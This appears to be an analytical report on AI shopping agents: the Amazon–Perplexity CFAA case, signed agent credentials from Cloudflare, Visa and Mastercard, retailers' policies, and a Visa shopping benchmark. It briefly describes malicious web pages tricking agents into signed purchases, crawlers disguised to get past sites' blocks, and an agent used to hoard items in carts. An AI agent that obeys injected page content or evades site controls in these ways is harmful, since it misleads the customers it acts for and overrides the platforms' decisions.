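Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law. To win, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond the authorisation it had, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Protected computers include any computer used in interstate commerce, so Amazon's servers qualify. Amazon also sued under a similar California law, which covers anyone who accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to do so.

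On March 9, 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity from using its agent in the password-protected parts of Amazon's website while the case continues, according to MLex's *Amazon wins injunction against Perplexity AI in US litigation* (2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whatever its customers had allowed. On this view, an agent needs the customer's permission to use her account and Amazon's permission to use its computers.

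Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and the court paused the injunction before it took effect. In its opening brief, Perplexity argued that the injunction would let platforms use criminal law to block competing technology that their users had chosen to install (summarised in PPC Land, *Perplexity fights back*, 2026). At the hearing in June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction under a law that Congress passed decades before such agents existed (Riley, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*, 2026).

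On August 4 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion turned on access rather than authorisation:

1. To access a computer is to enter it. The court took this meaning from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision.
2. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that means a person. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".
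3. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but neither activity enters Amazon's computers.
4. So the customer accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity did not.

Amazon was unlikely to win, even though it had forbidden the Assistant, because Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. The court did not hold that a customer's permission overrides a platform's refusal. It reached the same result under the California law, which defines access more broadly, but under which liability still depends on which person accessed the computer or caused the access.

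The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access to Amazon was a crime, customers who switched on the Assistant might be guilty of helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to make them criminals. Amazon said it would be harmed because the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the judges expected customers to blame the Assistant for that rather than Amazon. They also found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited.

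EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, thinks the court got both the law and the technology right, because users operate the tool. The third step is the easiest to dispute. A customer may type one sentence and leave Perplexity's servers to decide how to carry it out, so saying that she alone entered the site is a little artificial. The argument is more convincing when she picks the product and watches the purchase than when she leaves the Assistant to work unsupervised.

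### Earlier cases on access with a user's consent

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision about an outside company that used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Facebook could withdraw the company's access even though users had shared their passwords. Any access after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised. Amazon had sent Perplexity a similar letter.

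The August opinion distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it. The earlier court had mostly discussed authorisation and had assumed, with little analysis, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. Power Ventures had also caused messages to be sent on Facebook directly from its own systems, whereas Comet's requests went through the customer's browser.

The judges also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court case about a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers. That court found that the extension did not access Meta's servers. Comet's Assistant does more than collect data, but its developer also has no direct contact with the platform's servers.

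Ropes & Gray also compare the ruling with *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, another Ninth Circuit decision, from 2022, which held that collecting publicly available data from a website is not access "without authorization". *hiQ* does not settle the dispute over Comet, because Amazon accounts are behind a password. But both decisions limit how far companies can use the CFAA against unwanted software.

The later history of *hiQ* is less encouraging for Perplexity. After the case returned to the district court, the judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The court entered a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. A company can therefore win the argument about hacking and still lose access to the website under contract law.

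### Agents that work differently

The Ninth Circuit kept its ruling narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They judged only who was likely to win on the evidence so far, which concerned a single product. The result could be different for products with other designs.

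| Design | What contacts the platform's servers | Position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| BrandTotal's extension, which collected data already sent to the user | The user's browser | A district court found no access by the extension |
| Comet's Assistant, as the appeal court understood it | The user's browser, guided by Perplexity's servers | The user probably accesses the site, not Perplexity |
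| Power Ventures' service | The company's own systems | The company broke the law by continuing after Facebook objected |
| An agent on its developer's server, using a customer's login | The developer's server | Open, but closer to *Power Ventures* |
| An agent acting without any user's instructions | Depends on where the agent runs | Open |

Suppose a customer gives her Amazon password to an agent that runs in a data centre. It buys the same charger on the same instructions, but now the developer's computer contacts Amazon, even if hers is switched off. Cooley warns that agents that do not go through the user's computer carry a greater legal risk. The best explanation is that liability under the Act depends on who enters a computer, regardless of who benefits. The developer's liability can therefore depend on where the browser runs, even though Amazon receives the same order.

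The ruling gives developers a legal reason to run agents on their users' own computers. Websites also find those agents the hardest to detect, so the ruling may encourage the design that is hardest for platforms to block.

An agent that makes more decisions itself would raise a separate problem. A customer who tells it to "keep the house supplied", rather than to "buy this charger", has not chosen each purchase and may not know that the agent has gone to Amazon. In a comment on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says that a software provider may become the legally responsible party once it does enough to help its users, although nobody yet knows how much help is enough.

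Goldman gives the example of *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software for buying scarce event tickets. As he understands the facts, ticket brokers ran the software, but its supplier, RMG, relayed their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. A similar lesson from copyright law appears on the legal blog internetcases: a company that builds a system specifically to produce an unlawful result may be responsible even if a customer operates it. In the blog's view, Comet is closer to a general-purpose tool.

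This reasoning is hard to apply to an unaccountable agent. If software is a tool that cannot legally access a computer, someone else must have done so. With Comet, the court could say the customer had accessed the site. Without a customer, a judge would have to hold the developer or whoever launched the agent responsible, or conclude that nobody had accessed the site. Even if the judge held one of them responsible, Amazon would benefit only if it could find them.

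### What has happened since August

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their systems (MLex, 2026). It also accused the judges of refusing to follow one of the court's earlier decisions. The court denied the request on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

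The lawsuit continued in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, the new complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. No court has found that Perplexity misled anyone. But the August ruling depended on a particular account of how Comet worked, so new evidence on that point could matter a great deal.

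Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended complaint. Eslinger (2026) reported in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that, at a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. A claim about what employees did themselves could avoid the main obstacle in the August ruling because it concerns the actions of people rather than of a tool.

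By December 1 the judge had dismissed some claims but allowed those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. Amazon may try to prove those claims but has not won them. The Ninth Circuit had ruled on the version of Comet described to it, so a mobile version that worked differently would need its own analysis.

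### What a platform can still do

Amazon can block an agent without a court's permission. On September 20, less than seven weeks after losing in the Ninth Circuit, it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Meta had declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse.

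Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, because it uses them from secure storage. Amazon also argues more broadly that a business should be able to decide whether to take part, which Meta's security claims do not address. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take their orders. The comparison leaves out the customer, who already has an Amazon account and may want help using it.

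Amazon can also enforce its terms against its customers. According to a footnote in the August opinion, the outcome does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through private terms of service. Amazon could warn a customer who uses a forbidden agent, or close her account if its terms allow that. The threat of losing the account would strongly deter someone who relies on it, though Amazon would lose her business if she left.

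Those terms are less useful against the company that makes the agent. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's rules on agents are addressed to the users who deploy them, not to third parties such as Perplexity. To win a contract claim against Perplexity, Amazon would therefore need to show either that the company is bound by terms its users accepted or that it accepted terms itself. Ropes & Gray also mention claims for unfair competition and trespass to chattels (wrongful interference with property, here a company's servers). The appeal court left such claims open.

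A customer's breach of a platform's terms would be harder to treat as a hacking offence. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access by entering off-limits parts of a computer, such as restricted files, but not by misusing information they are allowed to access. IAPP takes this to mean that breaking a website's terms is not enough. Goldman nonetheless asks whether Amazon might now bring claims against users, since the Ninth Circuit identified them as the people who accessed Amazon's site.

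Goldman sees risks in both directions. If every website could attach legal penalties to its rules about software, people could unknowingly get into serious trouble by not checking whether each site allowed their browser or assistant. But websites need some power to refuse visitors to stop real attacks, and Amazon had made its wishes clear. A rule that protects customers' choice of software also makes it harder to act against the software's suppliers.

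## Signed credentials that let agents through

Amazon complained that neither Comet nor Muse identified itself. A shop that wants to admit some agents and refuse others needs identification that other software cannot copy. An agent credential is meant to provide this through cryptographic proof of which agent is making a request and who vouches for it.

Cloudflare, Google, Visa and Mastercard have worked on signed credentials for AI agents since 2025. These credentials make it much easier for a website to recognise an agent it wants to admit. They do less to keep other agents out, because software without a credential can still try to pass as a person.

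### How Web Bot Auth works

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025 as a way for automated visitors to sign their requests to websites using public-key cryptography. A signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Only the secret key can produce a valid signature, and anyone can use the published key to check the signature and confirm that nobody has changed the message.

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out a recent version, a September draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. A signed visit has five steps:

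1. The agent's operator publishes its public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs each request under HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), an existing standard for signing web traffic. The signature covers at least the name of the website, and the agent also sends an expiry time and the address of the key.
3. The website, or a security company working for it, fetches the public key and keeps a copy for later visits.
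4. It checks that the signature matches the key and has not expired. It may also check a one-time value, called a nonce, so that nobody can use the same signature twice.
5. If the checks succeed, the website applies its own policy. It can admit the agent, limit its requests or block it.

The one-time value is optional in this draft. Without it, anyone who obtained a signature covering only the website's name could use it to request any page there until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, which still allows a lot of misuse. Patton (2025) of Cloudflare told an IETF mailing list that he and a colleague feared these signatures might not be secure enough for the purpose. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, but the September draft does not require this.

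A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds a key published at a particular address. As Meunier and Major acknowledge, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can start again at a new address. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

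An unaccountable agent could get its own Web Bot Auth identity, since it needs only a key and somewhere to publish it. A website that admits only operators it knows would still turn the agent away. But the agent could leave its requests unsigned, as human visitors do, and Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is no evidence of who sent a request. Websites still need bot detection to find software that doesn't sign its requests.

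Web Bot Auth works best for agents on their operator's own servers, where the operator can protect the secret key. It is harder to use for agents inside a user's browser, which are already the hardest for websites to detect. If every copy of the agent contained the same secret key, somebody could extract it and sign requests from other software. If each user had a separate key, websites could use it to track her, a risk Meunier and Major warn about. The operator could instead sign each request on its own server, but it would then learn which websites she visits.

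The protocol was also still a draft in September 2026, although the IETF working group's charter, *Web Bot Auth*, set April as the date for submitting the main specifications for approval. The charter excludes identifying an agent's user and tracking an agent's reputation, so other systems have to do both.

### What Visa and Mastercard add

Visa (2025) announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, in October. The protocol builds on Web Bot Auth and adds a registry. Visa vets an agent before adding its public key, so a shop that finds the key there knows that Visa has approved the agent, which it could not learn from a key on the operator's own website.

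The agent's signed request must also include a tag showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, that Visa and Mastercard both require this tag and the one-time value. The signature applies to one shop and one page, according to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the guide that accompanies its sample code.

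With the customer's consent, the agent can give the shop her email address, phone number or loyalty number, or a reference to a card the shop already has on file. It can also send payment details. Finextra's *Deep dive the role of Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol in agentic commerce* gives the example of a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the card details the agent will type into the checkout form. The shop could use it to check that the agent typed in the same card.

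Mastercard's Agent Pay uses similar signatures and its own registry. It adds a payment token, which replaces the card number and is valid only for one agent acting for one user. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* says that a customer can set limits on such a token and that the shop never sees the customer's card details. If the system works as intended, a thief who copies the token cannot use it in different software. Visa's tokens can also be tied to one agent and given spending limits, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar*.

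### One purchase from browsing to payment

Suppose the woman who wanted concert tickets uses an agent registered with Mastercard, and the ticket seller uses Cloudflare. Before the sale, she links her card to the agent and sets a $1,000 limit. Mastercard issues a token that only this agent can use on her behalf.

When the tickets go on sale, the agent requests the page and signs the request with the tag for browsing. Cloudflare gets the agent's public key from Mastercard's directory, unless it already has a copy. It checks that the signature is valid and within its time window, which is one hour in Cloudflare's published example. It also checks the tag and makes sure it has not seen the one-time value before.

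The seller then decides whether to admit the agent. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would automatically admit every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard, even if the seller's other bot rules would block it. A seller using this setting would in effect leave the decision to the card networks.

The agent chooses two seats and sends another signed request, this time with the tag for paying. Cloudflare repeats its checks. The agent gives the seller the token instead of a card number. The seller's payment processor passes the token to Mastercard, which matches it to the woman's card. Her bank then approves or declines the payment as usual.

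The agent needs signed requests to get into the shop and a token to pay. It might never reach the checkout without an accepted signature, even if its token is valid. If its signature is valid but it has no means of payment, it could look at the tickets but not buy them.

### Proof of what the user authorised

The agent makes the Web Bot Auth signature itself. If it misunderstands its instructions, it can sign a request to buy the wrong thing, so a shop that wants evidence of the customer's wishes must get it from the customer.

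In Google's AP2, the woman's signed mandate provides this, and the agent adds its own signature for the particular order. If she is present at checkout, she can approve the final order herself.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent uses a similar chain of signatures. A card issuer or another trusted firm signs a credential that links the user to her key. She signs her instructions with that key, and the agent signs the purchase. Mastercard has released the design as open source and built it to work with other firms' protocols, according to Concordium's *Visa, Mastercard and Experian Built Agent Trust at the Payment Layer*.

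Either system would leave a record that the customer, the seller and her bank could use in a dispute.

| The customer's complaint | What the signed record would show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent spent $1,200 and her limit was $1,000 | Her limit and the higher price | Who bears the loss |
| She wanted Friday and the agent bought Saturday | Whether she specified a date | What she meant, if she did not |
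| She never approved the purchase | Whether her key signed the limits | Whether someone else was using her device |
| A malicious website misled the agent | An order signed with the agent's key | Why the agent placed it |

The record is most useful when the customer's instructions were precise. If she signed only "two tickets, up to $1,000", the Saturday tickets are within her limits, so the record will probably help the seller. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use Trust and Identity to Build Agentic Commerce* reports a similar view from the payments industry, that firms need to keep a customer's original instructions to check her consent later.

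Visa's protocol alone would give the seller less evidence, because the signatures would show that an approved agent asked to pay on a particular page at a particular time but would not necessarily include the customer's limits. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* raised the question of who would be responsible if an agent exceeded its authority, but Visa's head of growth, Rubail Birwadker, gave no details of how the company would handle such disputes.

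### Which questions each scheme answers

A shop deciding whether to deal with an agent may want to know which agent it is, who is behind it, what the user authorised and whether it will behave well. The table covers the first three questions. *Agentic commerce needs an identity layer*, a post by Didit, which sells identity checks, warns developers not to treat the competing schemes as interchangeable.

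| Scheme | Which agent is this? | Who stands behind it? | What did the user authorise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | One that signs with a key from a known address | Does not establish this | Does not cover this |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | One that Visa has approved | A developer known to Visa; the agent may also identify the customer | Browsing or paying, as stated by the agent |
| Agent Pay | One registered with Mastercard | A developer known to Mastercard, and the cardholder | Payments within the token's limits |
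| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | One whose key the user approved | The user who signed | The limits she signed |

None of these signatures shows whether the agent will behave well. If a malicious web page tricks an approved agent, the agent's next request still has a valid signature. After Visa has vetted an agent, its operator could also replace the AI model behind it without changing the key.

Credentials can still help with behaviour indirectly, because they let a website recognise the same agent on each visit, keep a record of what it does, and block it if it causes trouble. But on an agent's first visit, the website has no record of its own and has to rely on someone else's vetting.

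### Getting on and off the lists

Web Bot Auth has no approval process. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that each operator publish a "card" listing its agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. This would save websites some research, but operators write their own cards, so a dishonest operator could include false information.

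Visa is more selective but has disclosed little about how it chooses agents. Birwadker told VentureBeat that approved agents meet Visa's "standards for trust and reliability", but did not name the standards or say whether Visa charges a fee. At the October 2025 launch, the company declined to say how many agents it had approved or how long approval takes. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how shops can recognise a "Visa-approved" agent but does not give the approval criteria.

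In 2026 Visa introduced an Agentic Directory of agents and merchants it has verified. Visa says merchants used its protocol and the directory in a pilot, which one participating travel company called "early days". A shop that relies on the directory can see that an agent passed Visa's checks, but without knowing the criteria it cannot judge how far to trust those checks.

Neither card network appears to have publicly announced removing an agent from its registry. The closest known case involves Cloudflare's verified bots, an older list of crawlers and other bots. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from the list in August 2025 after accusing the company of disguising its crawlers to reach websites that had blocked them. Perplexity disputed the accusation. Cloudflare did not need a court's approval, and the removal could affect Perplexity at any website that relied on the list.

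Removing a credential does not always take effect immediately. Web Bot Auth has no separate way to cancel a key, so an operator whose key is stolen has to delete it from its website and wait for other sites to refresh their copies. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, a site may keep a copy for a day. Card networks and banks can probably stop a payment token faster, because they process each payment.

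### Who decides which agents may operate

Supporters of signed credentials think they will make agents more accountable and stop older fraud systems from blocking honest customers' agents, a problem that Visa's *From bot to buyer* describes as common. Meunier and Major point out that the usual ways of identifying bots work poorly, because any software can copy the name another bot gives in its requests, and operators that rent cloud computers often share network addresses. With a signature, a website can block one operator without blocking others that use the same address.

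Critics worry about the same power to single out an operator. VentureBeat warns that Visa's approval process could favour large technology companies over startups, or come under pressure to exclude competitors and politically controversial firms. Cloudflare's planned setting would strengthen that concern, because if many shops automatically admitted agents approved by the card networks and blocked other bots, a developer without approval would be shut out of all of them.

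Defenders can reply that nobody needs permission to use Web Bot Auth, and that each website can still admit agents that Visa has not approved. The IETF charter also requires the working group to consider the effects on the open web and avoid creating bottlenecks. This argument is strong for the protocol but weaker for the registries built on it, because a small shop has little reason to assess hundreds of agents when it can use somebody else's list.

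The effect on small developers is harder to predict. Publishing a key is much cheaper than buying dedicated network addresses, so Meunier and Major think their protocol will help small operators as well as large ones. A July 2026 draft submitted to the IETF describes shared directories that would publish keys for many independent operators, while each operator kept its own secret key. But a developer who publishes a key may still fail to meet Visa's undisclosed criteria.

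Customers may also lose some privacy. A person can usually browse an online shop without giving her name. In Cloudflare's example of Visa's protocol, even an agent that is only browsing acts for a specific cardholder, and it may pass on her contact details if she consents. Many customers will value the convenience, especially if they already have an account with the shop. But they will be less free to refuse if shops start to require this information before showing agents their prices.

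*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for websites to control bots without identifying each one. A bot's operator first registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether the operator meets a published policy. The anchor might require proof of a registered company or a payment of $100. It then issues a signed endorsement.

The bot uses a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that it has a valid endorsement without revealing which one. The website, or a service working with it, then gives the bot an anonymous credential with a limit on how often it can be used. The website learns which anchor endorsed the bot but cannot tell that anchor's customers apart. The credential lets the website limit each bot's requests but not single out a competitor's bot.

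Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that websites could not use these credentials to keep lists of allowed and forbidden bots or to audit what a particular bot had done. They also acknowledge that one operator could obtain many credentials if registration were cheap. The proposal is at an early stage and has not had much security analysis.

Anonymous credentials also leave someone in charge of admission, because the anchors decide whom to endorse. If there were several anchors, a developer rejected by one could at least apply to another. An anchor that asked only for $100 would admit any agent with the money, including an unaccountable one, whereas an anchor that required a registered company would usually have a person to contact if something went wrong.

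Concordium, which promotes its own identity product, objects that Visa and Mastercard designed their schemes around payments. The schemes were not built for an agent that needs to prove which country its principal is in, or to identify itself to a firm that does not take cards. A company that rents out computers for cryptocurrency would need another way to find out who is responsible for the agent, and it may not want to know.

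## Commercial pressure to admit agents

Signed credentials let a shop recognise an agent, but the shop still has to decide whether to sell to it. Most shops have no legal duty to identify their buyers, so the decision depends largely on money. If agents bring in enough sales, a shop that blocks them will lose business to competitors, which gives it a reason to loosen its checks.

### What a shop gains and loses

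Shops that admit agents mainly gain sales they would otherwise have missed. A customer who asks an agent to find a cheap kettle may buy from a small shop she had never heard of. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* suggests that smaller sellers may welcome agents for this reason, even if agents also push prices down. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, thinks assistants could become a new way to attract users, according to Expansión's *¿Una IA puede pedir un Uber por ti?* (2026).

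Fraud is the most obvious cost. If a thief's agent buys something with a stolen card, the cardholder disputes the charge and her bank takes the money back from the shop, which has already sent the goods. Honest customers can also dispute charges when an agent buys something they did not want.

An agent can also do harm without buying anything. In October 2026 The Verge found that a customer could use Meta's assistant, Muse, to stop others from buying items at The RealReal, a secondhand designer shop, by repeatedly adding them to a cart. The shop then updated its bot protection (Apetrei, 2026, *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*). Airlines pay for every flight search, so a large number of searches by agents would cost them money even if nobody booked.

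Advertising may matter more than any of this to a large marketplace. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), and EMARKETER expects $83 billion in 2026. Advertisers pay to reach people, and a sponsored listing has little value to them if an agent goes straight to the cheapest charger. Amazon says it has to filter out views by AI software before it charges advertisers.

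Amazon gives a different reason for keeping agents out, saying that Perplexity's Comet provides a "significantly degraded shopping and customer service experience". Perplexity replies that easier shopping means more sales and happier customers, but that Amazon would rather show people ads. A Perplexity spokesperson told The Verge that a personal shopper who has to work for the store is a sales associate. Both companies are defending their own business. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, and Perplexity's agent is much less useful to its users if it can't shop at the largest online store.

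A shop may also lose contact with its customers. If people tell Muse what they want and never visit the shop's website, Meta learns their habits and can decide which shops they see. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with customers.

### When admitting agents pays

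A hypothetical shop sells an item for $100 that cost it $90, so it earns $10 on a genuine order. If the order is fraudulent, the shop loses $105, made up of the $90 item and a $15 dispute fee.

If a share *p* of agent orders is fraudulent, the shop earns an average of 10(1 − *p*) − 105*p* dollars per order. It makes money as long as *p* is below 10/115, or about 8.7 percent. On 1,000 agent orders, it earns $4,250 at 5 percent fraud and loses $1,500 at 10 percent.

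The break-even point moves when the shop's costs change.

| Situation | Genuine order | Fraudulent order | Admission pays if fraud is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | +$10 | −$105 | 8.7% |
| The shop pays $1 per order to check credentials | +$9 | −$106 | 7.8% |
| The card issuer covers 80% of fraud losses | +$10 | −$21 | 32.3% |
| Half the genuine buyers would have come anyway and seen $4 of ads | +$3 on average | −$105 | 2.8% |

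Requiring a credential reduces fraud, but it also slightly lowers the fraud rate the shop can tolerate, because checking costs money. Suppose 120 of 1,000 agent orders are fraudulent, and accepting all 1,000 would lose the shop $3,800. If the shop accepts only agents with a credential, and 800 of the 880 genuine orders have one but only 20 of the fraudulent ones do, fraud falls to 2.4 percent of accepted orders. The shop then makes $5,080, although it turns away 80 genuine orders.

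Shifting liability for fraud from the shop to the card issuer leaves the amount of fraud unchanged but makes the shop care less about it. If the issuer covered the whole loss, the shop would keep the $100 from a sale even when the buyer was a thief, so it would have no financial reason to check agents. The issuer would then have a reason to check them, and could decline payments from agents it did not recognise.

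The last row helps explain why Amazon and a small shop might reach opposite decisions. When a customer would have bought from the shop anyway, her agent brings no new sale and costs the shop $4 in advertising. If more than about 71 percent of buyers are like her, the shop loses money by admitting agents, even with no fraud. Many of Amazon's customers would probably shop there without an agent, but a little-known shop may get most of its agent orders from people who would never have found it otherwise.

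### How shops have changed their policies

Retailers and travel companies have moved in both directions since 2025.

| Company | Policy towards outside agents |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocked more AI crawlers in August 2025 and Muse in September 2026 |
| eBay | Has banned unauthorised purchasing agents since February 2026; blocked Muse from browsing in November |
| Target | Lets agents browse in some cases and blocks them in others |
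| Shopify | Added a warning to bots on its merchants' sites in July 2025; has since opened a catalogue of a billion listings to agents |
| Walmart | Announced orders through ChatGPT in October 2025; later became a partner of Muse |
| United Airlines | Announced limits on outside agents in November 2026 |
| Southwest Airlines | Lets ChatGPT users see its flights |

eBay's policy is the most revealing, because it is less strict than it first appears. Its user agreement now names "buy-for-me agents" and bots that place orders without human review, but Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, shows that the ban applies only to agents without eBay's express permission. Mingas (2026), in *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*, notes that a separate eBay policy for bots made an exception for Google's shopping bot. EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control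 over AI shopping agents* presumes that the ban also spares OpenAI, which had worked with eBay on a trial of its Operator agent.

When eBay blocked Muse in November, it said it had no blanket ban and was talking to possible partners about how outside agents could bring it new customers, but it did not explain why it had blocked Muse. After the block, Muse sometimes sent users to other websites that copied eBay's listings, so the block did not keep those listings out of Muse's answers.

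United's limits are broader because they also cover bookings through travel agencies and price-comparison sites. United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) gives three reasons: customers may expose their passwords, agents may make unintended purchases, and an agent that checks a passenger in might break federal rules that require a person to confirm that the bags contain no banned items. The third reason justifies stopping agents from checking passengers in, but not from buying tickets. Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, told CBS News that United wants to avoid another powerful intermediary and the cost of searches by bots.

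Southwest, Expedia and Booking have chosen to work with OpenAI, and The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform* contrasts Amazon's block on Muse with Walmart's partnership. Such deals put some pressure on companies that refuse, because a customer who relies on an agent will see Walmart's products and not Amazon's. But Amazon may yet admit agents on terms it sets. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in 2025 that he expected the company to "partner with third-party agents" over time.

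### How much agents buy

Commercial pressure to admit agents is weak so far because agents buy so little. In the week of Halloween 2026, outside agents booked four Uber rides and placed about 500 Uber Eats orders, out of 320 million trips and deliveries, or fewer than two per million. DoorDash counted several hundred agent orders, compared with 993 million total orders in its latest quarter, according to Infobae's *Muse, el asistente de compras con IA de Meta* (2026). Osmonbekov's *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (2026) reports that Airbnb also saw negligible activity.

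These counts may miss agents that order through a customer's own browser, because they look like the customer. Even if the true numbers were a hundred times higher, they would still be tiny. Uber is also unlikely to be keeping the numbers low by refusing agents, since it offers tools for connecting outside services to its platform. Few people seem to want an agent to call them a car, at least when the app already makes it easy.

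The card networks report many more partners than purchases by agents. Visa (2026) says over 175 card issuers in 45 markets have joined Agentic Ready, its program for preparing companies for purchases by agents. In November it extended the program to shops and the firms that process their payments, with more than 140 participants, including PayPal, Stripe and J.P. Morgan Payments. These participants are testing whether their systems can recognise and process an agent's payment. A company can join the program without accepting orders from the public's agents, and Visa does not report how many purchases agents have made.

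Mastercard reached an agreement with OpenAI covering its Agent Pay system and other payment services. Shop Pay, Shopify's checkout service, also uses Agent Pay on several AI platforms. But Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, told investors that the market was in its "early days" and that the numbers were not yet significant, according to The Paypers. Volumes were rising every week, and the company expected holiday shopping to speed up the growth. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) dates the first agent transaction on Mastercard's network to the third quarter of 2025, so the weekly growth started from almost nothing.

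Miebach's admission is more credible than most figures about this market because Mastercard has an interest in making the market look large. The company also told investors that agents' new uses of its tokens create room for pricing, which suggests it hopes to charge for them.

### How well agents shop

Poor purchases may be one reason people are reluctant to use agents. In November 2026 Visa published a benchmark of 22 AI models from 12 developers. Each model attempted 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a laptop, three times, for 990 runs in total.

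The customer in each task leaves out important information. In one task, she wants a television and mentions a brand that a relative recommended, but does not volunteer her budget or that she plays video games. To pass, the model must find out everything that matters to the customer, then buy a suitable product, or nothing if none fits. A model that picks the right television without asking enough questions fails, because Visa does not want to reward lucky guesses.

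| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Runs passed, all models | 57.2% |
| Runs passed, best models | 82.2% |
| Runs passed, worst model | 28.9% |
| Tasks in which a model passed all three attempts | 34.2% |
| Failed runs that still ended in a purchase | 54% |

About 23 percent of all runs ended in a purchase that Visa counted as a failure. The share of customers who would have received something unsuitable is probably lower, since the agent may sometimes have guessed right. The average also includes weak models that few people would trust with their money. The five most expensive models to run passed 67.1 percent of the time, compared with 50.2 percent for the five cheapest, so a company that saves money on its shopping agent may leave shops with more returns.

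The benchmark measures whether an agent understands what a customer wants, but it does not yet cover checkout or payment. A shop's fraud checks cannot catch an agent's misunderstanding, because the order comes from a real customer with a valid card and perhaps a valid credential. The shop finds out about the mistake when the customer returns the product.

Visa also surveyed US consumers for its Trust Index, published in September, and found that 72 percent had used an AI assistant but only 23 percent trusted AI to handle payments for them. Visa says its agent payment products are designed to close that gap, so it benefits if shops and banks believe that a lack of trust is holding agents back. It also has a reason to avoid making agents look hopeless, and it called the results promising in its announcement. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but independent researchers should repeat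 both studies. The survey is at least consistent with the tiny volumes at Uber and DoorDash.

### Looser checks or different ones

If agents become popular, shops will have more reason to admit them. They could relax their checks and accept more software of every kind, which would benefit unaccountable agents. They could instead replace a general block with a list of agents they recognise, which would help unaccountable agents little.

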